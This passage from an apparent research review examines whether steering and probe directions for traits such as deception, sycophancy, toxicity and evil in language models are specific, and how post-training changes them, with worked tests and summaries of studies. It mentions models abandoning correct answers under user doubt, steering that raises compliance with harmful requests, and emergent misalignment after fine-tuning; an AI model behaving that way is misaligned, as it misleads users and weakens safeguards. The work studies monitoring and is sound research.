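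*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Adapted to deception and toxicity, the steps are:

1. On one set of texts, fit two curves that convert the deception score into a probability, one for deception labels and one for toxicity labels.
2. On new texts, calculate the prediction error for each label, for example the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.
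3. For each text $i$, take the difference $\Delta_i = L_i^{\text{toxicity}} - L_i^{\text{deception}}$.
4. Test whether these differences tend to be above zero.

A significant result is evidence that the score predicts deception better. Any other result is inconclusive, since the sample may simply be too small.

The paper's example shows a difficulty with this method. A model for law school admissions, trained to predict first-year grades while hiding race, had scores that correlated at 0.10 with race and at 0.14 to 0.21 with three measures of success. The correlations suggest that the model predicts success better than it predicts race, but the formal test was inconclusive, which the paper takes as a reason to distrust the correlations. However, 93% of the applicants in the data were white, so giving every applicant a 93% chance of being white yields a log loss of only 0.25, whereas giving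 every applicant a 50% chance of above-median grades yields 0.69. Even a useless score would therefore predict race with less error than it predicts grades, and calibration does not change this.

Trait labels can also differ in frequency. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are toxic and 30% are deceptive, almost any score will have a lower loss when predicting toxicity than when predicting deception. Researchers can correct for this by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples for both traits, or by measuring how far each loss falls below the loss from guessing the base rate. They should also run the test in the other direction, checking whether a toxicity score predicts toxicity better than deception.

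In existing results, a trait's direction usually predicts that trait best, but it often predicts others well too. Radwan and colleagues built directions for 20 concepts, including emotions, styles and abstract qualities such as concreteness. The average AUROC was 0.97 for a direction's own concept and 0.83 for the other 19. They reasonably interpret the gap as evidence against one global axis of feeling, but 0.83 is high for concepts they describe as unrelated. That score is partly an artefact, because they reversed a direction whenever doing so improved its score on another concept, but a substantial shared component could also contribute.

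*Don't Ask* (2026) made a similar comparison between probe scores, using four concepts per model. It tested whether a probe's score at the start of a response correlated more strongly with its own score over the rest of the response than with any other probe's score there. This was true for 23 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, compared with 8 expected by chance. The median correlation was 0.37 with the same probe and 0.14 with the others. Independent labels would make this a stronger test, because the scores of a probe that consistently measures the wrong thing will also correlate with each other.

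A broad trait label can also hide differences within it. In *AgentDecept*, a combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation did worse on the combined set than the falsification probe did on falsification alone. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of positive records at a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns. Most of the positive examples were falsifications, so these results give little information about how well it detects concealment or equivocation. A researcher would need separate labels for each behavior to test whether a "deception" score predicts all three.

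## Testing whether steering one trait moves the others

A deception direction may predict lies much better than it predicts toxicity, yet steering with it may still change both. Detection relies on where activations lie along the direction, so it doesn't show how later layers will respond when steering changes those activations. Developers who want to steer with a direction therefore have to test separately what else it changes.

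### The steering matrix

To run this test, a researcher steers the model with each direction in turn and scores the answers for every trait. Entry $M_{ij}$ of the steering matrix is how much steering with direction $i$ changes the score for trait $j$, compared with unsteered answers. In this invented example, a judge model scores each trait from 0 to 100.

| Steering vector | Change in deception | Change in sycophancy | Change in toxicity |
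|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | **30** | 12 | 24 |
| Sycophancy | 8 | **25** | 2 |
| Toxicity | 10 | 3 | **12** |
| Random | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal, in bold, shows each vector's effect on its own trait. Each diagonal entry should be the largest in its row, but this comparison depends on how far each trait's score can rise. In *PERSONA*, the "dependable" vector raised its own trait by only 0.2 points because unsteered answers already scored 93.5, while the "careless" vector raised its trait from 2.8 to 83.8. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem because they concern a single trait, but they favour whichever vector is strongest overall.

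In the example, the sycophancy vector passes both comparisons. The toxicity vector narrowly passes the row comparison but fails the column comparison, because the deception vector raises toxicity twice as much as the toxicity vector does.

The matrix can also test for a single good-versus-bad axis. If every vector worked only through that axis, and effects were proportional to the size of the push, the rows would all be multiples of one another. The toxicity row is roughly a weaker copy of the deception row, but the sycophancy row has a different pattern.

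All the vectors should shift the activations by the same amount at the same layer. The answers should also be about equally coherent, because very strong steering garbles the text, and a judge may score garbled text as careless, deceptive or hallucinated. The safest approach is to try several strengths for each vector and compare only the strengths that produce similarly coherent answers.

### Why a random vector cannot show specificity

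Researchers often test a steering vector by comparing its effect with that of a random vector of the same length. All three vectors in the example easily pass this test, even though two of them have very similar effects. Passing shows that a vector changes behaviour more than a random one does, but not that it works through the trait it is named after.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, explain why with a simple model:

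$$M_{ij} = \lambda_i\gamma_j + \beta_j\,[i=j].$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the strength of vector $i$'s generic effect, such as a push towards bad behaviour of any kind, and $\gamma_j$ is how sensitive trait $j$ is to that effect. The specific effect $\beta_j$ appears only on the diagonal, where $i = j$. A random vector has almost no generic effect, so subtracting its result from that of trait $j$'s own vector leaves $\lambda_j\gamma_j + \beta_j$, which can be large even when $\beta_j$ is zero.

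A better control is the vector for a competing trait, built in the same way, because it also carries the generic effect. For two traits, Xu and Sun define the average specificity as

$$\overline{\text{Spec}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(M_{11}-M_{21}) + (M_{22}-M_{12})\big].$$

For deception and sycophancy in the example, this average is (22 + 13)/2 = 17.5. For deception and toxicity, it is (20 − 12)/2 = 4. Deception alone would give 20 for the second pair, mostly because the deception vector is stronger in general. Averaging over both traits removes the effect of that extra strength, unless one trait is also more sensitive to the generic push than the other.

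### How a judge can create spillover

The same judge model usually scores every trait, so a halo effect in its ratings can look like spillover. Suppose steering makes an answer rude but leaves every statement in it true. If the judge rates rude answers as more deceptive, the scores will show spillover from toxicity to deception even though the model has not become less honest.

The average specificity is less vulnerable to this than the individual entries. If rudeness adds the same amount to an answer's scores for both traits, the formula adds that amount once and subtracts it once, so it cancels. It also cancels when comparing two scores in the same row, because both belong to the same answers, but not when comparing two scores in the same column, where only one of the two vectors makes the answers rude.

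A researcher can measure the halo by giving the judge the kind and cruel truths from a contrast set. None of these statements is deceitful, so if the judge rates the cruel ones as more deceptive than the kind ones, the difference estimates the halo. Scoring each trait in a separate prompt helps reduce the halo, as does using outcomes that need little judgement, such as whether an answer to a factual question is correct.

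A second judge is useful, but judges can agree and still share a halo. In *PERSONA*, models from three companies gave nearly identical scores, and the main judge's ratings of 200 answers correlated at 0.91 on average with those of three human experts. However, the raters scored each answer only for the steered trait, over a wide range of steering strengths. The results therefore show that the judge can recognise nervousness, for example, but not whether it also rates nervous answers as careless. Xu and Sun's two judges agreed much less, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.34 on one of their two scores and 0.43 to 0.68 on the other.

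### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun applied their test to two ethical frameworks. Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. The two often recommend the same act for different reasons, so an answer can score high on both, one or neither.

1. The researchers gave a model 64 moral dilemmas with a neutral instruction to make a decision and explain it, then with the same instruction plus a definition of one framework. The framework's vector is the average difference in activations at the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32. Two other ways of computing the vector gave almost the same direction.
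2. They steered the model on eight new dilemmas, and later on 24 more.
3. A judge model scored every answer for both frameworks. Each score is the sum of three criteria worth up to 2 points each, divided by six, so it runs from 0 to 1.
4. As a positive control, they prompted the model with each framework's instruction instead of steering it.
5. They checked whether the average specificity was below 1/12, or half a point on the judge's scale, which they had chosen in advance as the smallest useful gain.

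The last step is an equivalence test, because with only eight dilemmas, a standard significance test could miss a real difference between two vectors. Xu and Sun required the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to lie below the margin of 1/12, or 0.083.

Prompting separated the frameworks almost completely, with an average specificity between 0.74 and 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Steering did not separate them. In the main experiment, specificity was below the margin for every model, computation method and positive strength, and the highest upper limit was 0.05. Over all 32 dilemmas, the standard vectors at the higher strength had specificities of 0.021, 0.012 and 0.001.

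Some of the evidence comes from comparing the answers directly, without a judge. At the lower steering strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in about 20% of the comparisons in Llama and OLMo and 59% in Qwen. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these identical answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered answer, so neither vector had changed the text.

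The identical answers in Qwen point to a weakness of the main experiment, which used only small pushes. The strongest push was between a sixth and a half the length of the average difference between the prompted and neutral activations. No vector improved its own framework's score enough to count as useful on the new dilemmas. Two vectors that have so little effect will pass an equivalence test even if they encode different things.

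Xu and Sun therefore also steered with the vectors at their full natural length and at twice that length. To check that the method can work, they did the same with vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones.

| Pair of vectors | Cosine | Specificity at natural length | Specificity at twice that length | Specificity of prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian and utilitarian | 0.85–0.90 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.80–0.98 |
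| Optimistic and pessimistic | 0.2–0.5 | 0.05–0.17 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.69–0.95 |

At twice their natural length, the tone vectors moved the answers by more than the margin in every model, each towards its own tone. The framework vectors' effects exceeded the margin only in OLMo, where both vectors lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian vector lowered it more. Those answers also fell below the study's quality limits.

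The contrast between the tone and framework vectors is weaker than it looks in the table, for two reasons. First, the tone vectors came from instructions that only name a tone, while the framework vectors came from full definitions. When the framework vectors were also built from names alone, their specificities at the natural length were 0.03, 0.12 and 0.08, not far below the tone vectors' 0.05, 0.17 and 0.11. Second, optimism and pessimism are opposites, so any vector that changes mood will separate them. Deception and sycophancy would be harder to separate, and more relevant to a safety monitor.

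### Splitting two vectors into shared and specific parts

The geometry explains much of the result. Any two vectors can be written as

$$\mathbf{v}_K = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_U = \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{d},$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is half their sum and $\mathbf{d}$ is half their difference. If both have length 1 and their cosine is $c$, the specific part $\mathbf{d}$ has length

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

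With $c$ = 0.875, this is √0.0625, or 0.25, so the specific part makes up about 6% of each vector's squared length and the shared part about 94%. A developer would have to steer with the Kantian vector at strength 4 to push the model one unit along the specific axis, and this would also push it 3.9 units along the shared axis. For small pushes, the pair's average specificity is a quarter of what a push of the same size along the specific axis alone would achieve.

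Based on the measured cosines, the specific part of the framework vectors makes up 5–8% of their squared length. For a pair with a cosine of 0.2 to 0.5, like the tone vectors, the specific part makes up 25–40%.

The shared part seems to encode a request to apply some framework, whether or not that framework is ethical. It was closer to the direction for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework than to the direction for an irrelevant paragraph of the same length as the definitions. It also had a cosine of about 0.7 with the shared part of two instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective. Steering with it alone shifted answers towards one framework, Kantian reasoning, in all three models. A random vector of the same length did so too, and the difference between the two effects was clear only in OLMo.

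Steering along the specific axis alone worked better, but only at high strength. At its natural length, the vector recovered about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than a random vector of the same length as the framework vectors. At four times its natural length, it recovered 19–43%, while a random vector of similar length recovered at most 13%.

The models can still distinguish the frameworks, since they did so easily when prompted. Xu and Sun also replaced the last prompt token's activations at every layer with those from a framework prompt, but this recovered at most 2% of prompting's effect. The model apparently keeps using the instruction's tokens while it writes, so a vector taken from a single position may miss most of what distinguishes the frameworks.

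### Semantic axes and human ratings

Two studies measured spillover across many more pairs by steering how a model represents words. Both built axes such as kind–cruel and soft–hard by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms, and compared words' positions on these axes with ratings from 1,750 US survey respondents. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) used token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words before the first layer. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) used activations from 30–50% of the way through the model.

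| | Token embeddings | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma-3, 1 to 27 billion parameters | Llama 3, 3 and 70 billion parameters |
| Material | 28 axes, 301 words | 32 axes, 360 words |
| Correlation with human ratings, by axis | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to above 0.8 |
| Variance of word scores on three components | 40–55% | Above 70% |

The first component ran from good to bad in both studies, as in Osgood's ratings. In the embeddings, the third component resembled his activity dimension, but the second ran from plain to colourful rather than from weak to strong. In the activations, the second and third components matched the human components only after rotation.

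The choice of words does not fully explain the low dimensionality. In a principal component analysis of the 32 axis vectors themselves, three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the axes had been at right angles, three components would have accounted for 9%.

To measure spillover, the researchers moved a word's representation along one axis and asked the model about another. For example, they pushed "winter" towards "beautiful", then asked whether the model associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". They changed only the word's representation, so the push could not directly favour either answer.

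In both studies, spillover grew with the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest Gemma model, steering along one axis in the most closely aligned pairs changed ratings on the other by about 10 percentage points. Both the spillover and the effect on the steered axis were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Kozlowski and Boutyline reasonably conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general, not that its axes are more independent.

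A simple linear account predicts this relationship. Steering a word along one axis also moves it along the second, in proportion to the cosine, and the model's rating depends on the word's position on that second axis. But the model might also infer, as people tend to do, that a beautiful winter is probably a kind one. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could write "a beautiful winter" in an unsteered prompt and measure how much the kindness rating rises. Only spillover beyond that amount would be specific to steering.

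Whitening the embeddings reduces off-target effects, but when Kozlowski and colleagues did this, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. Part of the overlap between beauty and kindness reflects how people use the words, so a steering matrix with only zeros off the diagonal isn't necessarily the right goal.

### Vectors that stay mostly on target

In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60. If both traits lay on a single bad axis, or if steering simply spilled over linearly, steering one should have a large effect on the other. The table gives the scores after steering.

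| Steering | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Nervous vector, strength 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Nervous vector, strength 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |
| Careless vector, strength 1 | Not reported | 83.8 |
| Careless vector, strength 2 | Not reported | 96.2 |

At strength 2, the nervous vector raised its own score by 83.8 points and the careless score by only 15.4. The careless column is the better evidence because the careless vector raised that score by 93.4 points at the same strength. If the two vectors are equally long, steering at strength 2 with the nervous vector also pushes the model by 1.2 along the careless vector. Yet a push of only 1 with the careless vector itself took the careless score to 83.8. The part the two vectors share evidently isn't what makes the model careless, unless the rest of the nervous vector counteracts it, which could happen if nervous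 writers tend to check their work.

We can't calculate average specificity because of the missing entries, and this is only one pair. A second test held the "outgoing" vector constant and varied the "compassionate" one. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 and extraversion from 84.2 to 86.1. This test is less demanding than the first because both traits are desirable and their scores had little room to rise.

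In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared sycophancy with truthfulness. They defined sycophancy narrowly, as abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"). They trained a probe on each attention head and steered the heads whose probes were most accurate. Steering against sycophancy reduced how often Gemma-3-4B abandoned correct answers. Steering along an existing truthfulness direction hardly changed that rate, though it improved the accuracy of answers both before and after the user's challenge.

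The truthfulness and sycophancy directions were also mostly distinct. Their average cosine across heads was −0.22, and the two traits shared 32% of their 32 most predictive heads. The negative sign is consistent with truthfulness being good and sycophancy bad, but the cosine would be close to −1 if the two directions were opposite ends of one axis.

The behavioural evidence in Gemma is weaker than it looks. In the main comparison of methods, steering reduced the rate of abandoned answers only from 40.7% to 34.4%. Accuracy after a challenge rose by 11 points, but the reported rates imply that more than half of that gain came from wrong answers that the model corrected, which looks more like an improvement in truthfulness than a reduction in sycophancy. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering reduced the rate of abandoned answers from 51.7% to 25.0%, compared with 42.7% for a random direction, and the whole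 gain in accuracy came from correct answers that the model kept. But the published comparison with truthfulness steering covers only Gemma. The earlier result that agreement and praise can be steered separately is stronger evidence that kinds of sycophancy can change independently.

### Steering with two vectors at once

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tested whether adding two trait vectors together makes the traits interfere with each other. The study steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 possible pairs of 19 general traits, such as evil, humour and conscientiousness. It added each vector at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5.

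| Outcome | Pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive: both traits stay strong | 64 | 0.13 |
| Dominant: one stays strong and the other falls by more than 20 points | 67 | −0.02 |
| Destructive: both fall by more than 20 points | 40 | 0.24 |

Combining the two vectors in a destructive pair weakened both traits. These pairs, which included evil with anger and evil with sycophancy, had the highest average cosine similarity. If their vectors all pushed the model along one bad axis, combining them should have strengthened both traits.

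The destructive pairs are only modest evidence against a single axis, because steering too strongly overall could also explain them. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.24 add up to a vector 1.57 times as long as either one. The study doesn't report how coherent the answers were under combined steering, and it has no controls with random vectors. All the destructive pairs consisted of traits that the model rarely shows without steering. None of the 51 pairs that included a default trait, such as conscientiousness, was destructive, but the model tends to show those traits regardless of the vector's effect.

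The design measures interference but doesn't test whether steering one trait moves the others. Filling in a steering matrix for these 19 traits would require steering with each vector alone and scoring the answers for the other 18 traits.

### Side effects on refusal

Developers care especially about the column of the matrix that shows whether the model still refuses harmful requests. *PERSONA* measured this for each vector in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without steering, the model fulfilled 25.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test. The rate rose to 29.1% with the careless vector and 29.8% with the inventive one, and fell to 21.1% with the nervous vector and 20.5% with the vector for consistency (a preference for routine). These side effects did not follow a good-versus-bad axis, since the model fulfilled more harmful requests when steered toward inventiveness, usually a virtue, and fewer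 when steered toward nervousness, usually a fault. They fit a contrast between caution and spontaneity better, though changes of 4 or 5 points on one test may partly be noise.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found much larger changes with a method that steers during training. Preventative steering adds a trait's vector while the model is fine-tuned on data that teach the trait, then removes the vector. This is meant to reduce how much the model learns the trait, because the vector already supplies it. The table gives the results for hallucination without the vector and with it at the highest strength.

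| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled | Hallucination score at highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the drop in fulfilled requests occurred at steering strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96%. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those and the target trait would have missed the drop.

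With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and inconsistent across benchmarks. For example, the share of harmful requests that Llama fulfilled rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each result comes from a single training run.

The hallucination vector may include a tendency to answer when the model should decline, which would affect both making up facts and complying with harmful requests. But these results don't show that the effect is specific to that vector. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data weakened refusal, and adding a different vector during fine-tuning might also have prevented that. One could test this by fine-tuning on the same data while adding the sycophancy vector or a random one.

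### What could reconcile the results

The contrast used to build each vector is probably the main reason some vectors are more specific than others. Xu and Sun subtracted a neutral instruction from a framework instruction, so the request to apply a framework remained in both vectors. *PERSONA* subtracted an instruction to suppress a trait from one to express it. Both instructions ask for a particular manner, so much of that request should cancel. In the training data of Genadi and colleagues, the two sides are the same conversation until the model either gives in or holds its position. Steering with a vector tends to change whatever differed between the two sides of its contrast, so matching the sides more closely should make the vector more specific.

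The choice of comparison trait matters almost as much. In the invented matrix, the sycophancy vector looks distinct from the toxicity vector, but it might be indistinguishable from a warmth vector. Comparing a vector with one for an unrelated or opposite trait is too easy a test. For a deception vector, the informative comparisons are with vectors, built by the same method, for the bad traits a developer would least like to confuse with deception.

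Steering strength can affect how different two vectors appear. Very weak vectors look equivalent because neither has an effect, and very strong ones can change every score as the text breaks down. The proportion of spillover may vary even within the usable range. The nervous vector's effect on carelessness was 24% of its main effect at strength 1 and 18% at strength 2. But strength alone does not explain why the framework vectors failed, because in two of the three models they remained below the margin even at twice their natural length.

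The layer can have just as large an effect. In *PERSONA*'s comparison of layers at strength 1, the careless vector brought the careless score to 84.4 at layer 20, but only to 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. A researcher who filled in the matrix at layer 15 might conclude that carelessness has no vector of its own. Xu and Sun found a similar but smaller effect in Llama, where one of their pairs reached the margin at layer 26 but not at layers 24 or 28.

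Cosines help to choose which competitors to test, but they cannot replace the test. They predicted spillover between word meanings well but greatly overstated it between nervousness and carelessness. Yap's agentic vectors had similar effects even though their cosine was near zero.

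## Comparing trait separation before and after post-training

Most of the evidence so far comes from post-trained chat models. If post-training changes how much trait directions overlap, a deception direction that passes every test on one checkpoint may fail on the next.

Post-training often has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make the better of two answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, such as solutions to maths problems, and rewards the correct ones.

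### Merging, sharpening or a change of strength

Post-training may lead a model to represent cruelty, deceit and flattery mainly as departures from its default assistant character, which would make their directions more similar. It could instead separate the traits more sharply, because lies and insults are penalised for different reasons in preference data. Or it may leave the directions unchanged and affect only how strongly the model expresses each trait. This last possibility would fit the persona selection model, which Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah proposed in 2026. Moskvoretskii and colleagues summarise it as the view that pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, and post-training elicits one of them.

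The cosine between the directions for two bad traits, corrected for unreliability, should rise if post-training merges the traits, fall if it separates them further, and otherwise stay the same. Researchers more often report other quantities, such as the cosine between a trait's direction before and after post-training. This measures drift, and two directions can drift a long way together without changing the angle between them. Another is the length of a direction, which measures how far apart the model places texts with and without the trait. The directions for all traits can get shorter while the angles between them stay the same.

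The overlap between two trait directions can change even if each direction drifts very little. Suppose each keeps a cosine of 0.99 with its base version, like the role vectors that *The Assistant Axis* compared between the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B. Each has then turned by about 8 degrees. If the two turned directly toward or away from each other, a cosine of 0.5 between them would have risen to 0.72 or fallen to 0.24.

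### A fair comparison

To measure the change in overlap, a researcher would take the following steps.

1. Choose one model family with a released checkpoint for every stage, such as OLMo-3.
2. Pass the same texts through every checkpoint and read the same tokens at the same layer. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) warns that two checkpoints may split identical strings differently, for example because one adds chat-template tokens, so the tokens need explicit matching.
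3. Report the split-half reliability of every direction at every stage, and correct the cosines for it.
4. Include neutral traits such as formality, to see whether all cosines change or only those between bad traits.
5. Build a second set of directions from each checkpoint's own answers, and report it separately.

Without the third step, more reliable measurement can make two traits appear to have merged. Suppose the true cosine between the deception and sycophancy directions is 0.60 at every stage. If both directions have a reliability of 0.60 in the base model and 0.90 after post-training, the observed cosine rises from 0.36 to 0.54.

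The neutral traits matter because post-training changes activations in general. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through post-training. The effective number of dimensions in its final-layer activations rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning. These shifts might change the cosine between any two concept directions.

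Directions built from a model's own answers need separate treatment because post-trained models refuse some requests, which changes the answers being averaged. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, malice and rudeness. In the base model, half of the evil answers differ from harmless ones by (4, 1) and half by (1, 1), so the evil direction is their average, (2.5, 1). Its cosine with an impoliteness direction of (0, 2) is 0.37. If the post-trained model refuses to write the more malicious half, the evil direction becomes (1, 1) and the cosine rises to 0.71. The traits then seem to have merged, even though the model represents every text as it did before.

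Whether a model reads or writes the text used to build its directions can affect the cosines between them more than the choice of model does. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, built emotion directions from passages that models read and from stories that they wrote. The rank correlation between the two sets of cosines was 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.09 in Mistral 7B. Among directions from written stories, changing details such as the token position, layer and chat template reduced the correlation to 0.02–0.03.

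No published study appears to report cosines among the directions for the traits that safety monitors target (sycophancy, deception, toxicity and evil) in both the base and post-trained versions of one model. Existing studies measure drift, transfer or strength, or compare other concepts.

### Trait directions through OLMo-3's training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues built directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They could extract working directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent answers showing the trait. The traits became steerable at different times. Steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas steering towards humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

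The earliest trait directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they still steered the fully post-trained model towards the intended trait. These traits are therefore at least partly present before post-training.

Steering towards different traits weakened at different stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only steering towards impoliteness, perhaps because the example answers are polite. Steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened at the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning reduced the effects only slightly further. These differences in timing fit a change in steering strength better than a merging of the traits.

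The researchers found a similar pattern when they steered each checkpoint with its own direction. So when a direction from the base model loses its effect after post-training, the reason is probably not just that the model now represents the trait along a different direction. Steering towards evil became stronger after supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to directions being easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but that cannot explain the increase in the transfer tests, where every direction came from the base model.

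On a two-dimensional map, the directions for evil and impoliteness followed parallel paths through pretraining, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the two representations may be intertwined. But two directions can change in similar ways without being close together. Supervised fine-tuning weakened steering towards impoliteness but not towards evil, which also counts against treating them as one trait.

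The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint is 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Directions from pretraining again steered the post-trained model, except for evil. Evil directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it, so a direction that forms early does not always transfer to the post-trained model.

They also built the evil direction for the base OLMo model separately from character descriptions, dialogues and narratives. All three directions steered the model towards evil, but the cosine similarities between them were below 0.5. Steering with the description direction produced more attacks by people whose pride had been hurt, while the dialogue direction produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. Part of the difference may be sampling error, because 72% of the description pairs passed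 the quality filter, but only 28% of the narrative pairs and 14% of the dialogue pairs did.

Given this result, a difference in prompts could be mistaken for an effect of post-training. A researcher might describe a character to the base model but give the chat model a direct instruction, as seems natural for each. The two models' directions for evil could then have a cosine below 0.5 even if post-training had changed nothing.

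The study mostly measures drift and transfer. It compares cosines across all four traits to check whether the choice of judge model matters, not to compare the base model with its post-trained versions.

### Emotions and morality in base and instruct models

Jeong's main experiment comes closer to the fair comparison, but it covers emotions rather than traits. Jeong ran the same short passages through the base and instruct versions of six small models. The passages describe people in 21 emotional states, including fear, gratitude and a neutral state. Each state's direction is the average activation at the end of its passages, minus the average over all 21 states. For each model, Jeong computed the cosine between the directions for every pair of states.

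Post-training hardly changed the pattern in five of the six families. The rank correlation between the base and instruct cosines ranged from 0.918 in Llama 3.2 3B to 0.985 in Mistral 7B and averaged 0.95, compared with an average of 0.83 between instruct models from different families. A rank correlation could miss a change that kept the cosines in the same order, such as all the unpleasant emotions moving closer together. Such a change would probably have widened the spread of the cosines, but their standard deviation changed by less than 0.01 in all five families.

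In Gemma-3 1B, the correlation was only 0.19. Jeong suggests that post-training reorganises emotion representations only in models where pretraining left them poorly organised. Measurement problems may also explain the low correlation. In the base version, the activations for unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, and the deeper layers were numerically unstable. Jeong recommends repeating the extraction at higher numerical precision.

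Other emotion studies also found little change. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), emotion vectors from six models correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.71 to 0.78. According to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Sofroniew and colleagues used the same probes on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model and found largely similar activation patterns, with consistent shifts from training. Using the same probes on both models cannot show whether directions rebuilt after training would be closer together.

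Stable emotion directions do not imply stable trait directions, because Jeong's passages describe other people's feelings, while post-training mostly targets the model's own conduct. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) has a comparison more relevant to whether post-training merges traits. It built a direction for the assistant's voice in OLMo-3 by subtracting texts in a neutral voice from matched texts in the assistant's voice, then compared it with directions for several moral foundations. The average absolute cosine was 0.076 in the base model and 0.085 in the instruct model. If post-training had made "good" and "like the assistant" nearly the same thing, this figure should have risen much further. The assistant direction does overlap with morality, with a projection of 0.51 onto a three-dimensional moral subspace, but the overlap was just as large before post-training.

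*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger change. It compared vectors for moral foundations with features learned automatically from the activations. The closest matches were fairness and loyalty in a base Llama model, but care and sanctity in the instruct version. Post-training may therefore change which moral concepts a model represents most clearly, but this comparison does not measure whether those concepts moved closer together.

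### Further fine-tuning of chat models

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular task. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four chat models on maths or programming, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, they compared the length of the difference of means before and after:

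$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert_{\text{before}}}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the two groups of texts have moved closer together. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ratio for some concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking, but left it fairly stable for stereotyping and for a preference for coordinating with other AI systems. Reinforcement learning largely preserved the distances between groups. The absolute correlation between changes in the ratio and changes in behaviour ranged from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking.

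The ratio does not account for the overall scale of the activations. If fine-tuning made every activation 10% shorter, every ratio would be 0.9, although the traits would be as easy to detect as before. The uneven results suggest that more than scale changed. They are also evidence against a single good-versus-bad axis, because weakening that axis should have affected all seven concepts. However, the study reports no cosines between concepts.

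Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found stronger signs of a general axis. They built seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy, in each of four chat models. Cosines between directions were positive within the desirable and undesirable groups, and between −0.20 and −0.45 across the two groups. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful and harmless data and tracked the average projection scores on neutral prompts. A single axis, running towards lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking, explained 78.6% of the variance in how these scores moved. After the researchers corrected for overlap between the directions, a single axis still explained 67% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model, so the overlap does not explain its dominance.

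But a model can move along this axis without becoming bad. In a matched test, training on safe advice about extreme sports moved the scores of the Llama and Qwen models 72% and 65% as far as training on dangerous advice did. Yet the four models tested gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time after training on safe advice, compared with 7% to 26% after training on dangerous advice.

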